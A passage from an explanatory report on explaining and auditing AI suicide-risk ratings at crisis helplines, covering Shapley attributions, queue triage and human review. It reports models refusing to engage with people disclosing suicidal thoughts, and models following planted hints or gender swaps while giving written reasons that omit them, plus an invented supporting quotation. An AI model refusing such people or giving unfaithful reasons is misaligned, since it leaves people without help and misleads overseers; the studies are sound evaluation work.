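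Low and colleagues also checked whether each model recognised phrases that clinicians considered unmistakable signs of a problem. One version of the similarity method, which compared the text with a single typical phrase per problem, had a fairly good average AUC of 0.82 on the Crisis Text Line conversations but recognised only 51% of the unmistakable phrases. Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such gaps because each phrase is rare. An auditor could run this check on any model without knowing how it works.

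### Predicting emergency interventions

Low and colleagues then used the similarity scores to predict which Crisis Text Line conversations would end with a request for emergency services. They trained a model on 3,500 conversations, half of which had ended that way, and calculated how much each feature improved its predictions.

| Feature | Importance |
|---|---|
| Lethal means for suicide | 5,107 |
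| Other substance use and overdose | 2,965 |
| Help-seeker's word count relative to the counsellor's | 1,951 |
| Police and incarceration | 831 |
| Depressed mood | 624 |
| Active suicidal thoughts and planning | 235 |
| Hopelessness | 180 |

These numbers are meaningful only relative to one another. Lethal means contributed about 28 times as much as hopelessness. The comparison group consisted of people who wanted to die but had no plan, means or timeframe. Lethal means would probably rank near the top in any model trained to tell those two groups apart, so the ranking is weak evidence about which signs matter most among everyone who contacts a helpline. Mentions of police may partly reflect discussion of the emergency visit.

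The importance figures also describe the model as a whole, so Callum's supervisor can't use them to find out why his conversation got its rating, or even whether a feature raised or lowered it. Low and colleagues call the method interpretable, but they define explainability as how easily a person can work through the steps from input to output, and note that this is harder for models that combine many decision trees. Their own model does this, so people can't easily follow its calculation even though they can read its features.

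The model did nearly as well with about the first three-quarters of a typical conversation as with all of it, so it could give a supervisor an earlier warning. It is harder to judge how good the warnings would be, because the model's score on precision (positive predictive value) and recall (sensitivity) has to be compared with the share of emergency cases, which the paper gives as 9% in one place and about 22% in another.

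Levi-Belz, Grimland and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting imminent suicide risk in a crisis hotline chat using machine learning*, used a model whose calculation is easy to follow. They counted phrases from 38 categories in 3,309 chats at Sahar, the Israeli helpline, and gave each category a single weight. All the chats involved suicidal thoughts, and in 312 of them staff had called the police or a child protection service. The strongest sign of such a chat was language about a specific plan and an intention to carry it out. The model found only 49% of these chats and had an AUC of 0.69, so it isn't accurate enough for staff to rely on.

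### Shapley values

The last approach leaves the opaque model unchanged and calculates an attribution for each word or phrase, a number showing how much it moved the rating. A widely used method relies on Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory and divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. The method treats the phrases as the members and the risk rating as the winnings.

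Suppose a text contains "goodbye" and "tonight", and a model rates its risk at 0.80. With both words removed, the rating is 0.05. With only "goodbye" put back it is 0.30, and with only "tonight" put back it is 0.15. How much each word adds depends on which one is put back first, so the method averages each word's contribution over every possible order.

| Order | Added by "goodbye" | Added by "tonight" |
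|---|---|---|
| "goodbye" first | 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| "tonight" first | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 | 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.30 |

The contributions add up to 0.75, which is exactly the difference between the full rating and the rating with neither phrase.

For a text with n phrases, let N be the set of all of them and let v(S) be the model's rating when only the phrases in S are present. The Shapley value of phrase i is

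φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the phrases in S come before phrase i. The second bracket is the change in the rating from adding i to S. With two phrases, each share is one half, which gives the averages in the table.

The result can mislead someone who reads it quickly. By themselves, the two phrases add 0.25 and 0.10. The other 0.40, more than half the total, appears only when they occur together, and the method splits it equally between them. A counsellor who sees 0.45 beside "goodbye" might think the word is alarming in itself, when many harmless chats end with it.

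Calculating the values also takes a lot of computing power. A text with 20 phrases has more than a million possible combinations, so software usually tests a sample and estimates the values. Someone also has to decide how to "remove" a phrase. Deleting it can produce a different rating, and therefore different attributions, than replacing it with neutral words. Both methods can create broken text unlike anything in the model's training data.

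### The krisenchat classifier

In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) applied Shapley values to chats from krisenchat, the German youth helpline. They used 1,348 sessions with people aged 14 to 25, 1,011 to train the classifier and 337 to test it. Three trained raters sorted the sessions into three groups: not suicidal, suicidal thoughts, and advanced suicidal engagement, which meant a specific method, an intention to act, preparations or an attempt.

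The classifier used a language model trained on 100 languages to represent each message, then a second network to follow the order of the messages. It classified 79% of sessions correctly, compared with 61% for an older method. It identified essentially all the non-suicidal sessions and mistook about 1% of suicidal ones for non-suicidal. It was less reliable at grading severity, with a sensitivity of 65% for suicidal thoughts and 72% for advanced engagement.

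These figures may not carry over to a working helpline. The researchers repeated sessions from the smaller groups until the test set had 420 cases, so its mix of risk levels was artificial. Some of the published confidence intervals also can't be right, including one whose lower limit is above its upper limit.

The model's probabilities were unreliable too. In a well-calibrated model, about 70 of every 100 sessions given a 0.7 probability of suicidal thoughts involve them. This model's probabilities for both suicidal groups tended to be too high below 0.5 and too low above it. Thomas and colleagues say the model needs recalibration before clinical use. The problem also affects the attributions, because they divide up the model's output even when it is wrong.

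Across all the sessions, the signs of suicidal thoughts included references to oneself, negation, low self-esteem and isolation. The signs of advanced engagement were similar, but also included absolute words (such as "always" or "never"), lethal methods and injuries. These signs fit earlier research and give an auditor some reassurance that the model had not learned something absurd. They are much less useful during a chat, because a counsellor who sees "I" and "not" highlighted in Callum's messages still doesn't know what to ask him.

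To protect privacy, Thomas and colleagues illustrated the highlighting with an invented session. In it, a girl mentions that her boyfriend has broken up with her, but the German phrase contains a typing error and the model gives it little importance. They present this as a sign that the model handles typing errors well. The model may instead have failed to recognise the breakup, and the attribution can't show which explanation is correct.

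### Explaining the data instead of the model

Opaque models for helpline chats often come with explanations that don't describe the models themselves. In *Predicting suicide risk in real-time crisis hotline chats integrating machine learning*, Grimland, Benatov and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network on more than 17,000 Sahar chats, about 17% of which involved suicidal thoughts. The paper is subtitled as an exploration of the "black box", and its best-known result is that chats with language about hopelessness had roughly twice the odds of involving suicidal thoughts.

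That result came from a separate regression, which compared phrase counts with the labels volunteers had given the chats, so it describes how suicidal and non-suicidal chats differed. The neural network may have relied on the same signs or on different ones, so a supervisor could not use the regression to check one of the network's flags. Shapley values are at least calculated from the ratings of the model they explain.

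### What highlighted words can miss

Words that usually occur together cause problems for attribution. If "pills" and "overdose" nearly always appeared in the same training chats, a model could learn to rely on either one, so the highlighted word might change when the model is retrained. This is a practical concern at krisenchat, where results varied with the random settings at the start of training.

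Negation makes single-word highlights hard to interpret. The girl in the invented krisenchat session writes that she has no specific plan. "Plan" is reassuring there only because of the "no" before it, and highlighting the two words separately hides that connection. Phrase counts have the same weakness, since they can treat "depressed" and "not depressed" alike. Highlighting whole clauses helps, but it shows less precisely what influenced the rating.

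The meaning of a word sometimes depends on another person's message. When the counsellor asks Callum whether he has a plan, the most important word in his reply is "yes". Highlighting it is useful only if the display also shows her question. Rao and colleagues' models were given only the caller's messages, so their input would not include the question. Thomas and colleagues also warn that a word has no fixed effect in this kind of model, which limits what an average across conversations can show about any one of them.

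Even a perfect attribution explains only the model's rating, not what put the person at risk. In the 2024 Sahar study, language about depression was associated with slightly higher odds that a chat involved suicidal thoughts. In Levi-Belz and colleagues' later study of the same helpline, it was associated with about 19% lower odds of imminent risk. This was because everyone in that study was already suicidal, and those who talked most about depression less often described an immediate plan, not because depression protects people. In the 2024 study, language about bullying was also associated with lower odds of suicidal thoughts, probably because many young people contacted the helpline about bullying and were not suicidal. A counsellor who concluded that depression or bullying lowers risk could be falsely reassured when someone mentions them.

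Attributions can still reveal a model's recurring errors. Rao and colleagues found that their model sometimes relied too heavily on negative emotional words and rated people who were not suicidal as high-risk. An auditor who saw that "awful" and "crying" had the highest attribution scores in hundreds of false alarms would know to correct the model's reliance on such words.

### Whether to prefer simple models

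Researchers disagree about whether high-stakes decisions should use only models simple enough for people to follow. Supporters of simple models argue that the explanation is the calculation itself. An explanation added afterwards is an approximation, and it may be least reliable in the unusual cases where staff most need it. A simple rule is also easier to correct. If Hangzhou decided that its one-month limit on life events was too short, it could edit one line and know exactly which ratings would change.

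The argument against simple models is that they can miss more people. In the 2024 Sahar study, a model based on phrase counts found 55% of the chats that involved suicidal thoughts, while the neural network found 78%. Their positive predictive values were almost the same, at 67% and 69%. For every 100 people with suicidal thoughts, the simpler model would miss about 23 more, and explaining why it missed them would not help them. *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk* also found that a neural network missed fewer higher-risk conversations than a model based on word frequencies.

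The gap varies, as the Reddit results show. Readable features can also improve an opaque model. After the researchers added training based on their phrase list, the Sahar network detected 78% of the suicidal chats, up from 73%. Low and colleagues generally recommend language models for their accuracy, but suggest that word lists or similarity scores might take priority in high-stakes decisions. They also suggest using both, so that a word list catches obvious phrases the language model misses.

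The choice should probably depend on what happens after the rating. If a flag only prompts a supervisor to review a conversation, finding more people in danger matters more than a complete explanation, because she can read the conversation herself. Highlighted words may or may not help her judge it better. The case for an explicit rule is much stronger when a rating might contribute to an emergency intervention. If the rating is based on answers that the counsellor has checked with Callum, he can point out any that are wrong before anybody calls the police.

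## Whether a model's written reasons can be trusted

Staff can also ask a language model to explain its rating in words. For Callum it might write, "High risk: he has a plan, has access to the means and will be alone on Saturday." That is much easier to use than highlighted words or a table of Shapley values. But the sentence could be true of Callum without being the reason for the model's rating. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the result.

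### How a model produces reasons

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it. If the instruction asks for the rating first, the model writes "high risk" before it starts to explain, so the explanation can't have influenced the rating. If software changed the rating to "low risk" before the explanation began, the model might well write equally fluent reasons for the new rating.

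*Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026) describes a system that first rates suicide risk in written posts and then searches each post for supporting phrases. The search takes the rating as an input, so it looks for different words at different risk levels.

The instruction can instead ask the model to give its reasons before its rating, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. The rating then depends partly on those reasons, but the model can still draw on the whole transcript, so something the reasons leave out may decide the rating. Reasoning models write out this kind of reasoning by default before giving a short answer.

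Whether a model writes its reasons before or after its rating, they tend to sound right because models learn from explanations that people wrote. Suppose that in a model's training data, conversations that began near midnight were more often high-risk. The model might rate Callum's risk partly on the time of his first text, yet cite his plan because a clinician would.

### Removing the cited evidence

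One way to test a model's stated reasons is to delete what they cite and see whether the answer changes. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) applied this test to six models, using 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named five clinical concepts behind its answer. The researchers then removed one concept at a time and asked again.

Researchers tested whether the concepts a model cited as reasons affected its answer by removing them from the question. One question described a newborn with facial abnormalities and a heart defect, and the model cited both. Its answer changed without the heart defect but not without the facial abnormalities, so the researchers counted only the heart defect as a real reason. Across all the questions, 23.3% of the cited concepts passed this test, as did 19.2% of the cited symptoms.

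*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 exam questions. Blanking out the part of the question behind each reasoning step changed the answer only about 10% of the time.

A reason can fail this test even if the model used it, so these results don't show that 77% or 90% of the reasons were false. Suppose a model rates Callum high-risk and cites his plan, the means and the date. If a tester deletes any one of these, the other two still justify the rating, so all three would fail the test even if the model had used them all. Deleting all the cited messages together would be more informative. If the rating stayed high, it would have to depend on something the reasons left out.

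Chance can distort the results in the other direction. When Bolla and colleagues asked the same question ten times, an average of about 12% of answers differed from the model's usual one. If the removal test used the same settings, random variation could account for much of the 23.3%. It might also explain why cited concepts seemed to matter more when the answer was wrong (39.8%) than when it was right (21.2%), since almost any edit to the question can change an unstable answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues that researchers shouldn't treat single runs as definitive. A helpline that tries this test should run every version of the transcript several times, including the unaltered one.

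Helplines also can't assume the percentages would be similar for their own conversations. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) points out that Afolabi and colleagues' test was small and covered only multiple-choice questions.

### Planting a hint

In another test, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint almost certainly caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention it.

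Afolabi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude a hint stating that a particular wrong option was correct. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude did so in 51% of cases. Mentioning the hint more often did not make Claude more accurate, and it still gave the wrong answer 80% of the time.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 openly available reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's stated opinion and clues hidden in the question's formatting or metadata. When a hint changed the answer, the models' reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. An earlier test that Young summarises found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

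A supervisor who sees only the model's final answer would often miss the influence of a hint that the working text mentions. Young's keyword search found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5% of the working text but only 28.6% of the final answers. Keyword searches are crude, and three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, but the gap between the working text and the final answers is much larger, at about 59 points.

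Helpline records contain many accidental hints. Suppose Callum's counsellor writes "not high risk, mainly needed to talk" in her notes, and the model receives them with the transcript. It could copy her judgement and justify it by citing his calmer messages near the end. A supervisor who took this as a second opinion would be counting the counsellor's opinion twice. A helpline can check for this by reversing the judgement in the notes on old conversations and comparing the model's ratings, or avoid the problem by leaving the notes out.

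### Changing a detail that should not matter

Researchers can also use paired bias tests to check a model's written reasons. If changing only a person's gender changes the model's rating but the reasons never mention gender, the reasons leave out part of the cause.

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) presented GPT-5.2 with a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue and explained this by citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, the model chose to swerve, so the stated principle could not explain both choices. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

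Some psychiatric studies have used the same kind of swap. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) describes one by Schnepper and colleagues (2025), who changed the gender of patients and their partners in published eating-disorder cases without altering the clinical facts. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) summarises another, in which Bouguettaya and colleagues (2025) gave four models psychiatric cases with different information about race. The diagnoses stayed mostly the same, but the treatment advice often changed when the patient was African American. A helpline that tested only risk ratings could miss this kind of bias, so it should also compare the model's recommendations.

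In *When Symptoms Are Not Enough*, Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues (2026) had five models screen 555 interviews about stressful experiences for mental disorders. All five classified depression more accurately in men than in women (91% against 82% for GPT-4.1 Mini). But the men and women had different histories, so the gap doesn't show that gender itself changed any answer. A swap, which changes only the person's gender in the same interview, would test that more directly.

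Gender can be relevant to suicide risk, so a helpline has to decide beforehand which details should leave a rating unchanged. That decision is easier for wording, which shouldn't affect a rating if the facts stay the same. When Bolla and colleagues reworded their questions without changing the facts, the models kept their original answers only 49% to 90% of the time.

### Reasoning models and suicide risk

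Reasoning models seem to offer a way around these problems because staff can read the reasoning they write out. *Reasoning language models for more transparent prediction of suicide risk* (McCoy and Perlis, 2025) tested this idea on notes from 11,954 medical and surgical hospital discharges. Of these patients, 1,995 later died by suicide or accident. McCoy and Perlis ran a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on an ordinary Apple computer and asked it for a risk score and a list of risk or protective factors.

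The reasoning model scored 0.64 on a measure similar to AUC, the same as the model it was built from, which did not write out its reasoning. GPT-4o scored 0.67. McCoy and Perlis conclude that neither the reasoning model nor GPT-4o is good enough for clinical use.

The researchers also sorted the reasoning text into topics and compared the topics with patients' outcomes. Among the patients rated most at risk, those whose reasoning text focused on substance misuse were more likely to have died. Text about lethal means was associated with a lower chance of death, perhaps because it often noted that the patient had no access to them. The "more transparent" in the study's title means only that staff have more text to read, because the study did not test whether that text produced the scores.

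The PsyCrisisBench results also suggest that reasoning adds little for most of this work. Deng and colleagues ran the Qwen3 family of models on the Hangzhou transcripts with reasoning switched on and off. Outputs averaged about 740 words with reasoning and 165 without. Reasoning generally improved the ratings of mood, but it gave no consistent gain for suicidal thoughts, suicide plans or overall risk. The best reasoning model did not differ significantly from the best one without reasoning on any of the four tasks.

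At 250 words a minute, a supervisor would need 40 seconds to read the shorter output and about three minutes to read the longer one. In those three minutes, she could read a good part of Callum's conversation.

### Making the model quote its evidence

A safer format has the model fill in a list of risk factors, as it could with the Hangzhou questionnaire, and copy the exact words that support each answer. Ordinary software then searches the transcript for each quotation and rejects any entry whose quotation it can't find. Afolabi and colleagues' instructions similarly required an unbroken quotation with the original capitals and punctuation.

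Suppose a model fills in the list before Callum has agreed to swap his shift.

| Item | Model's entry | Software check | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger within 48 hours | Yes: "can't see myself getting past Saturday" | Quotation found | The entry is right |
| Earlier attempt | Yes: "I've tried this before" | Quotation not found | Callum never wrote this |
| Company on Saturday | Yes: "my aunt rings most nights" | Quotation found | She rings, but he will be alone |
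| Access to means | Not discussed | Nothing to check | He said he has the means at work |
| Overall rating | Low, because of family support | Nothing to check | His plan and the date matter more |

The software catches only the invented suicide attempt. This is still useful, because a report of an attempt that never happened could lead a supervisor towards an emergency intervention. The check is also easy to run and understand.

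The aunt's phone calls illustrate a more common problem, in which a real quotation doesn't support the claim beside it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked models to answer clinical questions and support each claim with quotations from reference material. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. A claim failed if its quotations left any detail unsupported, so the claims that failed weren't necessarily false. But a tick labelled "quotation found" could easily make an answer look better supported than it is.

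Exact quotations can also mislead when the model cuts them short. For example, "I want to die" appears word for word in "I'm not saying I want to die". The software should therefore show the whole message, who wrote it and the message before it. It also has to allow small differences, or it will reject a genuine quotation because the model corrected one of Callum's typing errors.

Having the model point to a place in the text avoids the copying. *Beyond Final-Token Classification* (2026) presents a suicide-risk system that gives the exact character positions of its evidence, so it can't cite invented phrases. A helpline could store only those positions and display the words from the protected transcript, which would keep Callum's messages out of another log. But this doesn't make the explanation faithful, because the rating can still depend on any other part of the post.

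Omitted evidence is harder to detect because there is no quotation to check. Rating a post before gathering evidence can make omissions worse. In the system that *Beyond Risk Prediction* (2026) describes, a post that gets the lowest rating gets no evidence at all, so one mistaken rating leaves out every warning sign in the post. The system in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* also deletes its evidence at the lowest level. This matches its training data, where people had marked no evidence in 588 of the 611 lowest-level posts, but it would work badly for a helpline because a supervisor looking for missed danger would have no evidence to review. The model should fill in every item on the list before it gives a rating, including for low-risk conversations.

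A model can have all the evidence and still weigh it wrongly. Zhu and colleagues analysed the reasons GPT-4.1 Mini wrote before each yes-or-no answer in its screening of the interviews. On average, the reasons contained more mentions of symptoms when the model missed anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder than when it correctly identified them. In the missed anxiety cases, the reasons also contained more about coping, support from others and managing daily life. The model seemed to detect the symptoms but then give them too little weight. However, the researchers counted key phrases, so some of the symptoms they counted may have been ones the model described as absent. They also warn that the reasons may not show how the model reached its answers.

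Callum could be misjudged in the same way if a model gave too much weight to his job and his aunt. A published scoring rule would at least show how each factor was weighed. *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) describes another option, in which software first selects passages and then makes its prediction from those alone. A supervisor can then read all the text the rating could have been based on, and disagree. But if the selection leaves out Callum's remark about Saturday, the rating can't take it into account.

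### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues used this approach in *Risk and Refusal* (October 2026) to find out why models sometimes refuse to engage with people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Using requests unrelated to suicide, they identified a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing harmful instructions. In the two models that refused most often, the same pattern predicted which suicidal disclosures those models would refuse. Suppressing it cut explicit refusals to below 1%.

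This is stronger evidence of why the models refused than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and saw the behaviour change. It suggests that the models refused partly because they treated a person's distress like a dangerous request, whatever reason they gave.

Suppressing the pattern reduced refusals, but the share of replies that another language model judged to have at least one fault rose in five of six comparisons. Telling models that a message expressed suicidal thoughts did not reliably help, whereas instructions written with clinicians reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons. A helpline therefore shouldn't assume that a model which recognises risk will respond to it well.

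Other researchers are using internal activity to check written reasoning directly. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to detect where the reasoning stops being faithful. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) reports that Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used internal activity recorded before a model wrote any reasoning to predict whether it would use a hint. This worked as well as having another model read all the reasoning afterwards. These methods are still research tools, and they need access to the model's internals, which a helpline has only if it runs an open model. Goel and colleagues' study also explains refusals, not risk ratings.

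### When imperfect reasons are still useful

Written reasons contain some information about how models behave. Mayne and colleagues showed this by asking other models to predict what a model would do in a slightly different case, with and without its explanation of the original case. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. For example, if explanations raised the number of correct predictions from 80 to 85 out of 100, they would have removed 5 of the 20 errors, or 25%. A model's own explanation also helped more than one written by a different model, even a stronger one.

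But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next case wrong. A supervisor cannot reliably identify these explanations from their wording. In a small test by Afolabi and colleagues, five doctors found clear differences in quality between three models' answers to medical questions, while ten people without medical training rated all three about equally well. The comparison is rough because the two groups rated the answers on different criteria, but it fits the concern that fluent writing can hide poor reasoning.

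A model's written reasons can help a supervisor find the message about Saturday in a long transcript, even if they are unfaithful. But without tests on altered transcripts, they aren't reliable enough for an auditor, or for Callum if he contests the rating.

Persuasive reasons are most dangerous when they support a low risk rating. A supervisor usually reads conversations rated high and can catch a mistaken rating, but nobody may read a conversation that is mistakenly rated low and comes with a reassuring reason. For conversations rated low, the helpline could replace the summary with the unanswered risk questions and any messages that suggest danger.

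## How staff review automated risk assessments

A helpline can miss people in danger even when a person is in charge of every decision, because staff can correct only the ratings they look at. How the helpline arranges the review determines which ratings they look at.

| Arrangement | What staff see, and when | Error they can catch | Error they can't catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model orders the queue | Each conversation, once a counsellor picks it up | Someone at low risk whom the model ranked first | Someone ranked low who leaves before a counsellor answers |
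| The model flags and a person confirms | Flagged conversations, along with the rating | A false flag | A high-risk conversation that the model never flagged |
| The counsellor and the model rate separately, and a supervisor settles disagreements | Every conversation, before the model's rating | A risk that only one of them missed | A risk that both missed |
| Staff audit a sample afterwards | Finished conversations, flagged and unflagged | A pattern of errors | Any error in time to help that person |

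High-risk cases that the model misses are the hardest to deal with. If it rates Callum's conversation as low risk when he is in danger, the supervisor gets no alert to confirm or reject. His counsellor may still notice the danger, but without help from the model.

### Queue ordering at Crisis Text Line

Crisis Text Line has used software to order its queue since it launched in 2013. Its *Embracing AI to Save Lives* explains that staff first chose 50 words, such as "die" and "suicide", mostly by instinct. An opening message containing one of them went to the top of the queue, highlighted in orange. The list had the usual faults of a keyword filter, including false alarms over messages like "I'm not suicidal, just depressed".

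The charity then trained a model on the first messages of people whom counsellors later rated high-risk. On more than 45,000 new conversations, the model raised 52% fewer false alarms than the list and had a 13% lower miss rate. The charity doesn't give the miss rate itself, but if the list had missed 20 of every 100 people at imminent risk, the model would still have missed about 17. A later version, made of several neural networks, identified 86% of people at severe imminent risk, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis*. It read only the opening messages, so it would have had to rank Callum on his remark about Saturday.

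Ordering the queue by risk seems to have shortened waits for people in danger. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* cites a fall in the median wait for high-risk texters from 8 minutes to 3. The slowest quarter waited more than 35 minutes before the change and more than 11 minutes after it. Crisis Text Line's *Everybody Hurts* (2020) reports a better result, with 94% of high-risk texters served in under five minutes. The two sets of figures can't describe the same people over the same period. Neither source explains who counts as high-risk. If the term means the people the model ranked first, the figures leave out everyone it ranked too low.

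People who give up waiting are also missing from the training data. No counsellor rated them, so the model can't learn from their messages and the charity can't include them when it counts missed cases.

In an interview carried by Tri States Public Radio (2020), the charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, said that supervisors watched every conversation around the clock. Supervisors also decide whether to call emergency services. If they do watch every conversation, a person whom the model ranked low but who stays until a counsellor answers gets two human checks, one from the counsellor and one from a supervisor. However, Lublin didn't say how many conversations each supervisor watches at a time.

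The charity ranks the people waiting when they outnumber the available counsellors. boyd writes that she struggled with this for years, because opening messages don't reliably show who needs help most and the signals can be biased. She still supports ranking because minutes matter during a suicide attempt. A helpline could limit the harm from ranking errors by setting a maximum wait, after which anyone still waiting moves to the top of the queue.

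Public forums have a further safeguard because other members can read the posts. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* describes a system at ReachOut.com, a youth mental health site, that sorts posts into green, amber, red and crisis, and gives moderators a to-do list of everything except the green posts. If the system wrongly marks a crisis post green, the post drops off the list, but other members can still raise the alarm. Helplines lack this safeguard because the messages in their queues are private.

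### Cerebral's message detector

Cerebral, a US company that provides mental health care online, published an unusually detailed account of a system in which software flags possible crisis messages and a person confirms them. The system predates the current use of large language models and served a clinic's patients rather than a helpline's callers. Patients could message their care teams about anything from appointments to medication, and some wrote when they were in crisis.

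The detector first discarded every message that contained none of 275 words and phrases, such as "hopelessness" and "negative thoughts". It then scored the rest with a logistic regression, which gave each word or phrase a weight, added up the weights and converted the total into a probability that the message indicated suicidal or homicidal thoughts, self-harm or domestic violence. Cerebral trained the regression on 1,202 labelled messages.

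Every ten minutes, a script posted any message with a probability above 0.01 to Slack, a workplace messaging app, along with a link to the patient's record. A crisis specialist read the message, decided what to do, and pressed a button to mark it as appropriately or inappropriately flagged.

To set the threshold, Cerebral asked six clinicians, managers and data scientists how many false alarms they would review to avoid missing one crisis, and after discussion the group settled on 20. If a missed crisis counts as much as 20 false alarms, flagging a message with probability p of being a crisis is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 1 − p, which means p is above 1/21, or about 0.048. But Cerebral's model was not well calibrated, and on its data the threshold with the lowest weighted total of false alarms and missed crises was 0.01.

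In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages. The last two figures in this table are calculated from the published rates.

| Stage | Messages |
|---|---|
| Sent by patients | 102,471 |
| Passed the word filter | 9,795 |
| Flagged to specialists | About 780 |
| Confirmed as possible crises | About 515 |

The detector's reported sensitivity was 0.975 and its positive predictive value was 0.66. Specialists triaged messages a median of 8 to 13 minutes after patients sent them, depending on the day. Before the detector, responses took over 9 hours on average. Specialists typically responded to a Slack post within about a minute, so most of the remaining delay came before the post.

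This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so changes in staffing or in the patients could have contributed to the shorter waits. It also compares an earlier average, which a few very long waits can inflate, with a later median. The earlier figure seems to cover chat messages in general, while the later one covers only the messages that the detector flagged. Cerebral's staff helped to write the paper. Despite these problems, the fall from hours to minutes is so large that the detector probably caused much of it.

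The sensitivity figure is less reliable. Specialists reviewed every flag, but an unflagged crisis counted as a miss only if somebody later found it and recorded it in a spreadsheet. Otherwise, it counted as a correct decision. Company policy required staff to pass all crisis messages to the specialists, which should have revealed many of the misses.

The paper also gives two conflicting counts of the crisis messages that the word filter stopped. A table lists 28, but the text gives 4, which contained phrases such as "tired of being alive" that were not on the filter's word list. The smaller count fits the filter's reported sensitivity of 99.3%. If the larger count is right, the whole system's sensitivity was about 93%.

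The published threshold doesn't fit the results either. The paper gives 0.019 as the median probability for October's non-crisis messages, so a threshold of 0.01 should have flagged more than half of those that reached the model. Yet the model reportedly left 97% of them unflagged. Cerebral may have used a higher threshold in practice, and a helpline that copied the published one could get far more false alarms.

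An earlier test suggests how the detector might perform on harder messages. About a third of the 481 test messages were crisis messages, and many of the others came from patients in the week before a crisis. The detector flagged 88% of the non-crisis messages. Only 35% of its flags were correct, compared with 33% if it had flagged every message. Helplines hear mostly from people in distress, so their messages may resemble this test more than Cerebral's everyday mix of messages about appointments and prescriptions.

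### How many flags staff can read

Cerebral's specialists received about 25 flags a day, of which about 17 were correct. If only one flag in ten had been correct, as in the Hangzhou example, they would have had to read about 165 a day to find the same 17 people.

That might have been manageable at Cerebral, because the messages that passed the filter had a median length of 170 characters, about two or three sentences. Helpline conversations are much longer. An average Hangzhou call is about 6,500 words, which takes 26 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Reading 25 of them would take nearly 11 hours, and reading 165 would take more than 71 hours.

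If a model flags more conversations than supervisors can read in full, a helpline can show them only the passages behind each flag, but they then depend on the model's choice of evidence. It can also raise the threshold for flagging, but it will then miss more people at risk. Because the threshold affects staffing as well as risk, the people who will read the flags should help set it.

### Human reviewers behind a chatbot

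OpenAI has adopted a similar procedure for ChatGPT. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult name a friend, relative or caregiver, who then has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.

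A small team of trained people then reviews the case. If they think the concern may be serious, the contact gets a short message by email, text or app. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend*, the message says that the user "may be going through a difficult time" and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no part of the chat. OpenAI aims to complete each review in under an hour.

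Some of this is better than what helplines do. The user chooses in advance who will hear about a crisis, and learns of the flag before anyone acts on it. But the reviewers have less information than a helpline supervisor, who can ask a counsellor to put another question to Callum. Their target is one hour, which is a long time during a suicide attempt. OpenAI doesn't say how often they meet it, how much of a conversation they read or how often they reject a flag.

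The reviewers can stop a mistaken notification, but they can't help anyone the monitoring misses. In a test of ChatGPT Health, a related product, prompts to contact 988 sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios but failed to appear in some higher-risk ones, according to *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* (Becker's Behavioral Health).

The feature also does nothing for people who haven't set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that ChatGPT did not mention the feature to a new user, and at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not work in voice conversations. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told NPR that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up. She also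 said that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others.

Human review also reduces users' privacy, because somebody has to read what they wrote. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports on a proposed class action that accuses OpenAI of letting outside companies review conversations without users' consent. The claim is unproven and concerns ChatGPT conversations generally. A helpline that adds reviewers should expect similar objections unless it tells people about the reviewers.

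### What a second reader adds
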